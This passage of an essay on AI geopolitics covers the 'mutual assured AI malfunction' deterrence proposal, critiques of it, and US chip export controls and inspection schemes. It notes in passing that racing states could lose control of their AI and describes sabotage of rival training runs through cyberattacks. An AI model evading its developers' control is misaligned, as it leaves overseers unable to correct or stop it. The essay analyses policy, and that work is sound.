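States that can't agree might restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. A state that expects this has less reason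 to try.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. To make this situation more stable, they want states to explain how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to avoid mistaken attacks. They would use the prospect of attacks on AI projects to prevent a race, whereas *The Manhattan Trap* treats it as a reason not to race.

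MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. An important difference is timing. A government usually knows when a nuclear attack has happened, and retaliates afterwards. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before its rival has done anything irreversible, based on a judgement about what a research project will produce.

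Suppose, as an invented example, that a state would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded, and also 100 in a war. Sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 20% chance of starting a war. The state gains by attacking only if it is more than 40% sure that the project would otherwise succeed. If sabotage had an 80% chance of success and a 10% chance of starting a war, this threshold would fall to 12.5%. Better methods of sabotage therefore make the threat of sabotage more believable, but also make it more tempting to attack a project that would have been harmless.

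**Critics of MAIM doubt that states could tell when to act.** Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that a state watching outward signs such as chips and data centres could miss an important breakthrough and fail to stop a real threat, or mistake ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance and attack it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge. They argued that a project big enough to produce superintelligence would involve so many people and so much computing power that its leaders could never be sure foreign spies hadn't found it. This is convincing for today's large projects, but less so for a future in which a small team can do the work using AI systems as researchers.

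Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that sabotage would work reliably enough to deter anyone, since the developer may have copies of its model elsewhere and an attack might only delay it. Analysts at RAND have warned that strikes on another great power's territory could lead to a wider war. Leaders who fear such a war can't make a credible threat, while those who don't may cause one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence also worked without perfectly clear red lines, and that states can reduce the danger by discussing which projects would provoke them. Such talks would give the US-China dialogue a more important subject than reporting accidents.

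Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary software fault. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden cyberattacks could even lead a state to enter a confrontation unaware that its systems were already compromised.

MAIM would also do little about a race in which both countries advanced at the same pace. Neither would be making a sudden bid for dominance, so neither would have a clear reason to attack, but either could still lose control of its AI. The threat of sabotage might be more useful for enforcing a treaty. An agreed limit would make clear which projects were forbidden, and inspectors could provide evidence before anyone used force.

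### Export controls

The United States can also slow China's AI development without China's agreement by restricting the chips it can buy. According to Bessent, Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced AI chip available to China under licence. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules and extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

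These controls can slow a rival's AI development, since fewer chips mean fewer and smaller training runs. But a longer lead doesn't make AI safer if American companies keep racing each other. Controls reduce existential risk most clearly when they accompany a domestic slowdown, because they limit how much of its lead the United States loses by slowing down. They may also keep powerful chips away from a less careful developer, whatever American companies do.

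Enforcement depends on knowing where chips go, and smuggling makes that difficult. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to confirm their location. Governments that use such a system to enforce export controls could later use it to verify a treaty.

Controls can also make a treaty harder to reach. If the Chinese government believes America is trying to hold China back permanently, it has less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the latest restrictions would test the fragile improvement in relations.

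Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If he is right, controls will preserve a large American advantage for some time. But once China can supply itself, the United States will lose both its influence over Chinese developers and one of the best ways to count their chips.

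The United States could instead offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. China would get more computing power for ordinary uses, such as medicine and business software, as long as the chips stayed in registered data centres and inspectors could check that nobody was using them to train forbidden models. If the monitoring failed, the United States would lose out because China would keep the chips. Selling the chips in small batches, with each delivery depending on the results of the last inspection, would limit the loss. The offer would be most valuable to China now, while its own chips are still behind.
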